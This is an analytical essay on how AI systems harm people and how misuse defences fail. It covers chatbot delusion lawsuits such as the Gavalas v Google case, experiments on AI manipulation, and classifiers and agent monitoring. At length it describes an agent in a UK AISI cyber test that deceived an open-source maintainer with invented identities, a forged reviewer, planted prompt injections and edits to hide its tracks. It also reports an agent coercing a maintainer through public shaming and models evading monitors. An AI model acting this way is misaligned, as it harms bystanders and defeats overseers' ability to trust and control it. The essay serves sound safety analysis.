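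The Wall Street Journal reviewed chat transcripts, and its article, republished by To Vima, supports parts of both accounts. Gemini reminded Gavalas several times that it was a language model in a fictional role play, and sometimes tried to end the conversation, but then the story resumed. According to the reporter Peter Beck, Google wrote in its motion to dismiss the suit that Gemini once tried to end a conversation out of concern for Gavalas's safety, and that he replied that it had misinterpreted him. So Gemini apparently told him both that the story was fiction and, at least once, that it wasn't. A hotline referral does little if the same chatbot resumes the story a few messages later.

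The sources also disagree about how the story began. The Journal reports that Gavalas named the chatbot Xia, but AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* reports that the chatbot began calling itself Xia after the upgrade. Edelson says that Gavalas was asking whether the chatbot was sentient and became convinced that it was. Gavalas may therefore have been the one to raise the subject of sentience, which the story grew out of.

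The complaint attributes the missions' place, truck, robot and "accident" to Gemini, and Google's public statement doesn't address who thought of them. Most likely, Gavalas and Gemini built the story together and Gemini supplied the violent plan. The full logs could confirm or refute this, because they would show when each element first appeared and whether Gavalas had asked for it.

A third case lies somewhere between Chail's and Gavalas's. *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a suit against OpenAI and Microsoft by the heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman killed by her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg. The heirs allege that ChatGPT intensified paranoid delusions he already had and helped direct them at his mother.

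Companies have a reason to prefer the word "misuse" in such cases. Chow reports that when the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide, the company argued that he had misused ChatGPT. He may have broken the terms of service, but he wasn't directing the chatbot to harm others, and calling this misuse doesn't settle how much of the harmful content came from the model.

### What the 38 flags show

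One detail of the Gavalas case has spread widely: that Google's systems flagged his account 38 times and no human being looked at it. The complaint supports only part of this. It alleges that his messages produced 38 "sensitive query" flags, and that Google neither restricted the account nor stepped in. IBTimes UK describes the flags as markers of self-harm, violence or illegal activity. (What such flags can and can't detect is a question about misuse defences in general.)

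The claim about human review is weaker. Fortune (2026) quotes the complaint as stating that "no human ever intervened". IBTimes UK paraphrases it as alleging that no human ever reviewed the conversations, which goes further, since a reviewer could have read them and decided to do nothing. Edelson was more cautious. According to O'Brien, he told the Associated Press that it wasn't clear whether the most alarming conversations were ever flagged to Google's human reviewers.

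The same passage of the complaint alleges that no self-harm detection was triggered. That is hard to reconcile with 38 flags for sensitive content, some reportedly about self-harm, unless the flags were only logged and triggered nothing else. It is also hard to reconcile with the hotline referrals, although the model may have produced those without a separate detector. Google's internal records could show what happened after each flag.

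### The case in court

In May 2026, Google asked the court to dismiss the suit. According to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026), the company argues that the complaint is framed around the chatbot's design but is really about its output. Google also says that courts have consistently refused to apply product liability law, which was made for physical goods, to ideas and their effect on a listener, partly because doing so raises difficult First Amendment questions. In its July reply, covered in MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026), the company adds that decisions about when Gemini should refuse to answer are editorial judgments.

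The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion yet. The July reply is the latest reported step.

The nearest precedent is a case in Florida federal court. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, and Google after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let nearly all of the case proceed. She held that the companies had not shown, at that early stage, that free-speech protections barred it (Claims Journal, 2025). Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her reasoning that the claim arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

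Google relies on the same distinction but reaches the opposite result. The Gavalas complaint also makes design claims, about staying in character, emotional voice features and the lack of any response to the flags. But its most striking allegations concern particular sentences about a truck and a robot, which are easier to describe as expression. The California court also doesn't have to follow a Florida trial judge's ruling.

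The ruling won't establish who invented the missions. On a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim. The logs would be tested only if the case goes further.

### What experiments have measured

Lawsuits are weak evidence of how often chatbots persuade people to do harmful things, because nobody counts the users who received similar messages and ignored them. Controlled experiments can measure how much an AI shifts people's choices, but only for much milder acts.

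The closest experiment on dishonesty slightly predates current chatbots. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2024) paid people according to a die roll that only they could see, so they could earn more by lying. Before reporting the number, participants read advice from a language model or from a person. Advice that encouraged lying increased lying, while advice that encouraged honesty had no effect. The model's advice had the same effect as the human advice, and telling participants whether a model or a person had written it made no difference.

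Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to talk through decisions with one of three assistants: a neutral one, one with a hidden aim of steering the person towards a harmful option, and one with the same kind of aim plus a set of psychological tactics. The researchers measured how many people shifted towards the harmful options.

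| Assistant | Financial decisions | Emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 35.8% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 62.3% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The hidden aim added about 27 percentage points in the financial scenarios and 30 in the emotional ones. The tactics added nothing further, so a model evidently doesn't need to be given tactics to manipulate people. The groups were small, averaging fewer than 80 people each, and "harmful" here meant things like a poor purchase or a bad way of handling a quarrel.

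People with money at stake can also be misled. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), participants took a quiz in which they earned more for correct answers, while a persuader argued for a right or a wrong one. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got participants to choose the answer it argued for more often than human persuaders who were paid to succeed did, including when that answer was wrong.

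In the largest of these studies, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a model on 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. The model used manipulative techniques when prompted to, and it changed both beliefs and behaviour. Results varied by subject and country. More frequent use of manipulative techniques did not consistently predict greater success, so a developer that only counts manipulative phrases in transcripts could misjudge the danger.

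In all these experiments, the researchers decided which way the AI should try to persuade people. The experiments are therefore good evidence about how a person could misuse a persuasive model, but much weaker evidence about whether a model will start steering a user when nobody has asked it to, as the Gavalas complaint alleges.

Miller told Chow that nobody yet tests whether chatbots spontaneously persuade users of delusions, because such testing is so hard. He also said that Google's safety framework covered neither manipulation nor psychosis when the company tested Gemini 2.5, and that the manipulation tests it has added since are "very, very minimal". He speaks for a group that campaigns against Google's practices, and the DeepMind study is not minimal in size. But he is right that the study addresses a different problem from spontaneous persuasion.

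Some tests come closer. In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) ran eight language models through 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns, in which a simulated user became more and more delusional. The models tended to go along with the delusion, and offered a safety intervention in only about a third of the turns that called for one. But the script supplied the delusion, which makes the test more like Chail's conversations than what the Gavalas complaint describes. The test conversations were also very short compared with the 2,000 pages in that case.

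According to Fortune, Google has also cited a test of how AI systems handle self-harm, in which Gemini 3 was the only model to pass every critical scenario. Gavalas used the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* reports that Google has since announced a redesigned "Help is available" feature, which directs users to a hotline when a conversation suggests a crisis related to suicide or self-harm. A user excited about a secret mission may show no sign of such a crisis.

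None of the experiments asked anyone to injure another person, and no ethics committee would allow one that did. Researchers also cannot estimate the effect on violence by scaling up the results for die rolls and bad purchases, because most people who would report a two as a five would refuse to attack a truck driver, whoever told them to. The few who might not refuse could be isolated, delusional or in crisis. A short online study of paid volunteers is unlikely to include them, let alone involve them in daily conversations for six weeks.

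## Deceiving gatekeepers: the AI Security Institute incident of July 2026

An AI agent that needs a gatekeeper's approval can't simply pay for it, as it could pay a freelancer, because the gatekeeper's job is to check what they are approving. The agent also doesn't have weeks of friendly conversation to draw on, as a chatbot has with its user. If the gatekeeper would reject the plan knowing the truth, the agent has to deceive them about what they are approving or who is asking.

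Maintainers of open-source software are gatekeepers of this kind. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, but the change takes effect only when a maintainer, often a volunteer, accepts it. Other people then download and run the result, so one bad approval can put malicious code on many computers. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software the target installs. In July 2026 an AI agent attempted one against a real project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models.

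### The test and the numbers

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, the institute was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks on which agents practise hacking. The agent works alone over many steps to find a protected piece of data. AISI tested seven models in a total of 122 runs. It gave the agents access to the open internet so they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters meant to prevent misuse for hacking, to measure the most the models could do.

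On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff soon found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They ended all the runs within an hour of the alert and then reviewed them. In 10 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 separate actions beyond the limits of the test since 25 July.

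| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions | Share of runs (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 | 2.9% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The last column is calculated by dividing the third column by the second. Both GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from a single run, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives nine out of 43.

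By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two models about one time in fifty, but the test assumes that the runs were independent, and they were not. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. AISI also writes that most of the 19 actions arose from one agent's sustained activity. The table is decent evidence that Mythos 5 was more prone to this behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it doesn't show that Mythos 5 would do it in a fifth of all such tests.

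### Pressure on a maintainer

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours, according to the blogger Willison's (2026) description of a timeline in AISI's technical report. The agent's instructions mistakenly ruled out the route AISI had meant it to take. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's examination of the run, reports that the agent first tried approaches within the rules and failed. It then found that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub. It searched the site for projects that matched the theme of the exercise and picked one whose developers had no connection to the test. It planned to get malicious code into the project and wait for the machine to download it.

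The agent needed a maintainer's approval for that. It researched the maintainers, opened an account under an invented identity and presented its code as a fix for a crash. It emailed them posing as a person, and The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* notes that it switched to Danish for one who spoke the language. It also planted hidden instructions for AI coding tools, which could have got the code running without any human decision. This was prompt injection, with an AI agent as the third party planting the instructions.

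A member of the public who was suspicious of the agent's code then ran some of it in a sandbox, which the agent could briefly access, and warned everyone that the code was malware. The agent denied this. It invented a second person to say that they had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and it planned to wait a few minutes before posting the review so that it would look independent. The first account then thanked the second for its "independent verification". The agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity.

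A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. According to Bot Mutiny, the model was still pressing the maintainers when the run ended because it had used up its token budget (the amount of text it was allowed to process).

Deceiving a gatekeeper differs from deceiving a hired worker. Unlike the woman who registers a company for a pyramid scheme and sees only a form, a maintainer can read the code itself. But maintainers are busy, and they rely partly on whether other people have reviewed a change and vouched for it. The agent forged that evidence by inventing a reviewer, and a real second reviewer, whom nobody had assigned, exposed it. AISI credits a human maintainer with catching the code, but the maintainers had this outsider's warning, so the refusal is weaker evidence that a maintainer alone would have noticed. AISI writes that in several cases the margin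 between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

If the maintainer had accepted the change, they would have been an unwitting intermediary. They would have known they were approving a stranger's bug fix, but they would have known nothing about the exercise it was meant to solve.

### What AISI blames

According to AISI, the agent did all this to complete its task. The task was hard, and in some runs an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods. But the error can't be the whole explanation, because the agent sometimes behaved this way even when it had what it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

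The agents also had few limits on what they could do online. According to the technical report, as quoted by the legal news site Out-Law, nobody had "explicitly told" them what was prohibited on the internet. AISI says it had thought such instructions unnecessary for models with alignment training. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Nobody was watching the runs as they happened, and general network monitoring raised the alert three days after the first unsanctioned action.

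Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber filters attacked real targets. Those two conditions explain how the agent could reach a stranger, but they explain less well why it lied to that person.

The public can't use the models in this configuration, as AISI stresses, but a few outside organisations can use something closer to it. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to invited participants in a defensive security programme, without the safety classifiers built into Fable 5, its public counterpart. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic believes Fable 5's safeguards would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

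AISI also cautions that it saw a few events under very specific conditions and can't say how likely they are elsewhere. It has since been looking for cases it might have missed, and iTnews reports that it had scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their own incidents in the same weeks, though these mainly involved agents breaking into computer systems.

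### Did the agent think the maintainer was real?

If the agent thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise, it was lying within a game it had been told to win, but if it knew that the maintainer was a real person, it was willing to harm a stranger to finish a task. The deception doesn't show which it believed, because the agent would have had to fool a simulated maintainer too. In August, AISI called the evidence mixed.

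AISI's researchers then rebuilt the incident in a simulator with no internet connection (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They started each model partway through the attack, from a summary of the work so far. Agents on long tasks depend on such summaries because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The summary in the original incident used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people, which may well have misled the agent, so the researchers replaced them with neutral wording. They then added up to 16 clarifications of the true situation, and separately asked the models what they believed.

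Mythos 5 kept attacking more consistently than any other model tested. It sometimes did so even after the summary made clear that the maintainer was real and should not be attacked. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm a real person. Most of the other models showed some of this mismatch between answers and actions, but how much depended on the wording of the question.

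When Mythos 5 did claim that the maintainer was simulated, its reasons were poor. It pointed out that the maintainer's profile mentioned AI coding tools and invited contributions, as many real programmers' profiles do. It sometimes cited the clock showing 2026, which was the correct year. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 types of invalid reason across the models, all favouring the conclusion that the target was not a real person.

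The researchers consider this evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task acceptably. Less capable Anthropic models made these errors less often, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for completing tasks even when they reasoned badly, but they had no access to the training process and call their evidence for this indirect. They also relied heavily on the models' own reasoning and answers, which nobody yet knows how to verify.

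In a different experiment, Anthropic replayed the transcript of the incident many times from various points. According to Bot Mutiny, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points. The figure fell to 13% when Anthropic rewrote part of the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack had begun, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edited transcript showed that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that this reflects a kind of "momentum".

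The two sets of results are consistent, because AISI's replications all begin with the attack in progress, and Anthropic also found that the truth made little difference at that stage. Anthropic has an interest in its own model looking good, and a thought inserted into a model's reasoning may influence it more than a warning from someone else would. Still, the fall from 83% to 13% suggests that Mythos 5 is not indifferent to harming people. It seems more likely that the agent never properly considered the possibility of harm before it started, and explained it away afterwards.

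An independent review could test that interpretation. AISI announced in August that it would work with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and by late October it was giving METR transcripts and access. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a separate incident, in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face.

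### "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks"

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to the idea that these agents went rogue. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. AI systems have long found shortcuts that technically achieve a goal while violating their designers' intent. In this case, people built agents to find software exploits and placed them in flawed or deliberately permissive environments, and the agents hacked. Mitchell thinks talk of AI "going rogue" risks hiding those human decisions, and that the more immediate danger is people who deliberately give capable agents the tools and access to cause harm.

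Her argument about the task is good, because the task was adversarial from the start and tricking people is an ordinary part of hacking. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it concedes that its own design choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree".

But the task was to break into a simulated network. AISI writes that it never instructed the agent to deceive, and nobody asked it to deceive real people. A human security tester hired to attack one company's network would understand, without a written rule, that the job doesn't include planting malware in a stranger's project and inventing someone to defend it.

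The objection also does not easily explain why models given similar tasks behaved so differently. AISI found nothing unsanctioned in the 44 runs by the five other models, but some of those models may have been less capable, so this comparison is not decisive. Järviniemi and colleagues provide a better one. They put eight models through 100 invented hacking challenges in which attacking an outsider was a tempting way forward, and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

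| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The models' reasons for holding back differed too. Opus 5 and four others mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because of practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an email account. GPT-5.5's score of zero is therefore weak evidence that it would hold back without those obstacles.

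These rates come from simulations. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might act differently in a real setting. The newer Anthropic models often suspected that someone was testing their alignment, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether those models are better behaved or only better at recognising a test. Even so, a request to hack clearly doesn't lead every model to attack bystanders. Mythos 5 was not following instructions when it carried on after the summary had made clear that the maintainer was off limits.

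Mitchell's point is therefore stronger on responsibility than on the origin of the plan. AISI set the aim and let the agent pursue it unmonitored on the open internet, but the agent came up with the false identities. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, blames the lack of monitoring and thinks people must answer for what their agents do. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies scheming by AI systems, is more worried about the models. He points out that AI companies have enormous financial incentives to prevent this behaviour and still can't.

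John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, offers an explanation that draws on both sides. As The Decoder describes it, training can give a model different habits for different types of task. A model that recognises a hacking exercise may behave as it did in training exercises that rewarded only completion, without the caution it learned in other contexts. If Schulman is right, agents doing ordinary work should be less likely to deceive a gatekeeper. A case from five months earlier suggests that the problem also occurs outside hacking exercises, although much less is known about how that case happened.

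### Scott Shambaugh and the agent that attacked him

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun, running on the agent software OpenClaw, submitted a code change to the project. After Shambaugh rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him. Anthropic researchers, writing on the company's Alignment Science Blog, describe the attack as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision, and treat the case as a real-world warning about misaligned agents.

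In Shambaugh's case, the agent used public shaming rather than a false identity, and the code was not reported to be malicious. The incident arose from an unsolicited contribution, which maintainers routinely handle, rather than from a hacking exercise. The attack could also harm him outside the project. According to the blog AI Weirdness, one worry was that an AI system screening job applicants might find the post and treat it as true.

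After six days, someone who said they were the agent's operator came forward and denied directing it to write attacks on people. They supplied a copy of its operating prompt, a file that describes the character the agent plays and what it should do. AI Weirdness finds nothing obviously strange or hostile in the file and suggests the behaviour may have emerged without anyone intending it. But The Decoder writes that a human was "at least partly behind" the campaign.

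The operator's account is weak evidence of whether they ordered the post. Someone whose agent has just defamed a stranger has an obvious reason to deny ordering it, and a copy of a prompt doesn't show what else they typed, but neither fact shows that they are lying. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh considers several explanations, from an agent acting alone to an operator steering it. He concludes that for most people the exact answer doesn't matter, because personalised harassment is now "cheap to produce, hard to trace, and effective" in either case. He argues that if an agent can drift into writing such a post by itself, a person could easily get one to do so on purpose.

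That is reasonable for the person under attack, but it helps less with preventing the next case, because a malicious operator and a badly behaved agent call for different remedies. AISI could trace the invented reviewer to the model because it had set the task and kept the transcripts. Shambaugh had only the published post, the agent's public activity and a stranger's account to go on.

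## What misuse defences look for and what they would miss

The first warning in the AISI incident was a network alert about data leaving a test machine. The alert was an action-based defence, meaning one triggered by the action itself, regardless of who is behind it or why. An intent-based defence depends on recognising a person's harmful purpose, as when a model refuses to help a man who wants to defraud pensioners. Many real safeguards combine the two. A filter that blocks recipes for nerve gas blocks them for everybody, but the developer chose to block them because some of the people who ask might intend harm.

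Four cases from earlier in this story of agents and people make a useful test of each defence:

- A malicious operator tells an agent to run a scam.
- An agent with a harmless instruction hires an unwitting worker, like the woman who registers the company for Krook's pyramid scheme.
- A chatbot persuades its own user to carry out a plan, as the Gavalas complaint alleges.
- An agent with a legitimate task deceives a gatekeeper, as Mythos 5 tried to do.

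Only in the case of the malicious operator does the harmful purpose start with a person.

### Refusals and content filters

Refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. The model itself judges whether a request is harmful, based on the request and the conversation around it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September, refused 91.5% of a set of hacking requests written to get past the refusals of earlier models, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran these tests without its other safeguards, so they measure refusals alone.

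That is a real obstacle for a malicious operator whose request looks harmful. In the other cases there may be no harmful request to refuse. The woman who registers the company asks the agent only for her fee, and the maintainer only answers an email. In the Gavalas case, the complaint attributes the missions to the chatbot. On that account, the model would have had to refuse missions it had proposed itself. OpenAI also trains its models to act safely in simulated agent tasks, which could stop a model from hiring or deceiving people to carry out a plan of its own. But this relies on the model's alignment, which has already failed if the model came up with the plan.

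The wording of a request may also fail to show who needs protection. Someone who asks how to keep a relationship secret could be manipulating another person or could be the one under pressure. Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026), in *Agentic Relationship Harm*, tested a small model on 110 prompts, half from manipulators and half from their targets. Compared with a general safety instruction, a topic-specific filter that checked each reply before it was sent raised refusals to manipulators by 33.6 percentage points and protective advice to targets by 39.1 points. The automated judge found no harmful replies after filtering, but its scores also decided which replies the filter blocked, so the method partly guaranteed that result. Users whom a chatbot has persuaded are even harder to classify, because they may ask for help with violence the chatbot suggested and so look like both attackers and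 victims.

Classifiers are separate programs that check messages, so they don't depend on the main model's judgement. At OpenAI, a fast classifier scans every conversation for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. If it finds one of these subjects, a second model compares the response with a list of threats and blocks high-risk responses. For some uses, another detector monitors the model's internal activity and can pause a reply for a further check.

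The AI company holds all these signals, and most of them concern content. A filter that recognises a dangerous exploit can therefore block it whether a user asked for it or the model wrote it for its own ends. AISI had switched such filters off for its test, and they might have caught the malicious code. They would be less likely to catch the invented reviewer or a company registration form, because they screen for content such as cyberweapons and pathogens.

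OpenAI has other detectors for violence. Google apparently has some too, given the 38 flags alleged in the Gavalas complaint. But a flag protects people only if it leads to action.

### Accounts, identities and reports to the police

When an account passes certain risk thresholds, OpenAI may send it for a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. OpenAI judges the account by its history, including signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation. The company can then monitor the account more closely, apply stricter refusals, withdraw the most powerful abilities or ban the user. If another business has built a product on OpenAI's models, OpenAI may see only that business's account, so it lets the business attach an identifier to each of its own customers.

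Conversations about violence can also lead to a police report. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how trained staff assess flagged conversations in context and look at the user's behaviour over time. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. The police can also request records, but OpenAI gives governments user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). Unless the company reports a user, the police therefore usually need to suspect that person already.

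These steps can work as intended and still not prevent harm, as a case from British Columbia shows. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose owner had described scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the posts, and the company banned the account without telling the police (Van Dort, *Closing the Reporting Gap*, 2026). In February 2026 the police alleged that the same person had killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026).

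In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI said it had not found "credible and imminent planning" at the time. It later emerged that the suspect had a second account. Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* reports that the company promised to notify the police even where a user names no target or time. The rules OpenAI described in April allow for this. Nobody can know whether a police report would have prevented the shooting, but the filter, the reviewers and the ban had all worked as intended in the kind of case they exist for.

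The police rule might work better than most intent-based defences when a chatbot has persuaded the user. A man driving to an airport with knives is dangerous whether the trip was his idea or the chatbot's, so a reviewer who read the conversation in time could report him without knowing which. The report would still present him as the threat, and the chatbot would be unchanged. The rule wouldn't cover a pyramid scheme or a fake bug fix, because neither involves imminent violence.

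Identity checks are meant to establish whether a user can be trusted. OpenAI gives verified security professionals access to abilities it withholds from other users. With one form of this access, Daybreak Blue, Astra completed 92% of tasks that involved building a working demonstration of a software flaw, compared with 2.4% without it. Checking identity makes sense as a defence against impostors, but if the model itself is the danger, an honest professional passes the check and the model then works under fewer restrictions. In that case, OpenAI's monitoring, which stays on for these users, matters more than the check.

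In one case, an identity check could have stopped a deceptive agent. Mythos 5 invented a contributor and then a reviewer, and a code-sharing site that verified its members' identities might have rejected both without having to work out the agent's motives. Such checks would burden the many real contributors who prefer not to give their names to strangers.

### Suppliers and marketplaces

Suppliers can screen for orders that are dangerous in themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) recommends this for commercial orders of synthetic DNA. A company that makes DNA can check whether the sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen, and the result is the same whether the customer is a terrorist, an AI agent or a laboratory assistant who doesn't know what the order is for. The screening rules for RentAHuman listings work in a similar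 way.

Such checks work best when a plan needs something rare that few honest people buy, but most of the plans in earlier cases need ordinary things. The pyramid scheme needs a registered company, a hall and some printed scripts, and the hall's owner has no reason to refuse the booking. A marketplace has a slightly better chance of noticing the scheme, because it can see several jobs together if the agent posts them all there from the same account.

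The gatekeeper's own review is also one of these checks. Code that steals passwords does so no matter who submitted it, and anyone who runs it safely can find that out. The invented reviewer in the AISI incident was a direct attack on this kind of check.

### Monitoring what an agent does

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) distinguishes two ways the model could cause severe harm: a malicious person uses it, or it takes unauthorised actions when no malicious person is involved. The company has a separate monitor for unauthorised actions. It checks the agent's actions, the conversation and the chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes out before it acts) for signs that the agent is going beyond what the user intended, for instance by sending private data somewhere without permission. If the problem looks serious, the monitor can pause or end the task.

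This defence is the best suited to an agent that hires or deceives people on its own initiative, because it could catch the plan before a worker or maintainer receives any message. But it uses the user's instruction as its standard, which limits it in several ways.

An agent that faithfully carries out a fraudster's orders does not exceed them, so OpenAI has to rely on its misuse filters to catch the fraud. Vague instructions are harder to judge. If a user types "make me lots of money" and the agent starts a pyramid scheme, it is unclear whether the agent has exceeded the instruction or just followed it badly. A monitor that also checked whether the scheme was legal would have less trouble with this case.

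Persuasion is a bigger gap. OpenAI says the monitor covers all use of Astra with tools, so a conversation without tools would apparently fall outside it. When the monitor does pause a task, users of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may get to review the action and decide whether to continue. This review is useful to a programmer whose agent is about to delete a folder, but much less useful to someone whose agent has spent six weeks convincing them that they are both on the run.

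OpenAI discloses other weaknesses. The monitor runs while the agent works, so harm can occur before it intervenes. Astra also puts less incriminating material in its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it sometimes avoided detection in tests that told it to. Monitoring works much better when the monitor sees the agent's actions as well as its reasoning. In sabotage tests, GPT-6 Sol, a smaller relative of Astra, almost never got past a monitor that saw everything and that the researchers had tailored to the test.

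### The defences compared

The table sets each defence against the four cases. The entries are judgements based on how the defences work, and not results of tests.

| Defence | Type | Signal and who holds it | Malicious operator | Hired unwitting worker | Persuaded user | Deceived gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Mainly intent | The request; the model | Yes, if the request looks harmful | No, the worker requests nothing | Sometimes, if the user asks for help with violence | No, the gatekeeper requests nothing |
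| Classifiers | Mixed | Message content; the AI company | Yes, on the subjects they cover | Rarely, since the job looks ordinary | Sometimes, for violence or self-harm | For malicious code, but probably not for a false identity |
| Account review and bans | Intent | Account history; the AI company | Yes, if a pattern emerges | Rarely, since the operator looks honest | Sometimes, with the user as suspect | Rarely, since the operator looks honest |
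| Identity checks | Intent | Name and employer; the AI company or a marketplace | Only if the person can't pass | No | No | Only if the gatekeeper's site verifies contributors |
| Human review and police reports | Mainly intent | Signs of coming violence; the AI company, then the police | Yes, if violence seems imminent | No | Possibly, if someone reads the conversation in time | No |
| Supplier and marketplace checks | Action | The order or listing; the seller or site | If the item or job is suspicious | If the item or job is suspicious | Only if the plan needs a restricted item | Yes, if the gatekeeper examines the code properly |
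| Agent monitoring | Action | Actions and reasoning; the AI company | Not if the agent is following instructions | Possibly, if the hire exceeds the instructions | Not in plain conversation | Yes, if it recognises the deception |

The defences in the table are weakest when an agent hires people. None of them reliably catches an agent that gives ordinary jobs to honest workers, because the operator's request, the job and the worker's conduct can all be innocent. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning has the best chance, because the plan may be written there.

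### Small tasks in heavy traffic

Suppose that a plan consists of five tasks and that a filter has a 2% chance of flagging each of them. If the flags are independent, the chance that at least one task sets off an alarm is:

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096

If a filter has an independent 2% chance of flagging each of a plan's five tasks, it has a 9.6% chance of flagging at least one. If a filter that misses one task tends to miss the others too, that chance is lower, and could be as low as 2%. It can't exceed 10%, the sum of the five separate chances. To have an even chance of flagging at least one task, still assuming independence, the filter would have to flag each task about 13% of the time, and it would then probably flag many more harmless tasks as well.

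Even the 9.6% figure is too high, because it counts a single flag as noticing the plan. A reviewer who opens the flagged task will see a form to fill in or a hall to book, and may well dismiss the flag.

The second difficulty is the amount of harmless traffic. Suppose a million tasks include 50 harmful ones, and the filter flags 0.3% of the harmless ones. It would raise about 3,000 false alarms and, at the same 2% detection rate, one true alarm. At five minutes per alarm, reviewers would spend about 250 hours checking them all. Even a filter that caught all 50 harmful tasks would raise about 60 false alarms for each true one.

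These numbers are illustrative, but serious problems seem rare in practice. When OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Sol's work on 50,319 tasks from its own staff, its monitor raised 42 flags for more serious misaligned behaviour, or about 0.08%.

If one reviewer sees all five tasks together, the calculation no longer involves five separate 2% chances, because the reviewer makes a single judgement on much better evidence. A company registration, a hall booking and a script for a sales meeting are each unremarkable, but most people would recognise the scheme if they saw them next to a spreadsheet showing old members paid out of new members' fees.

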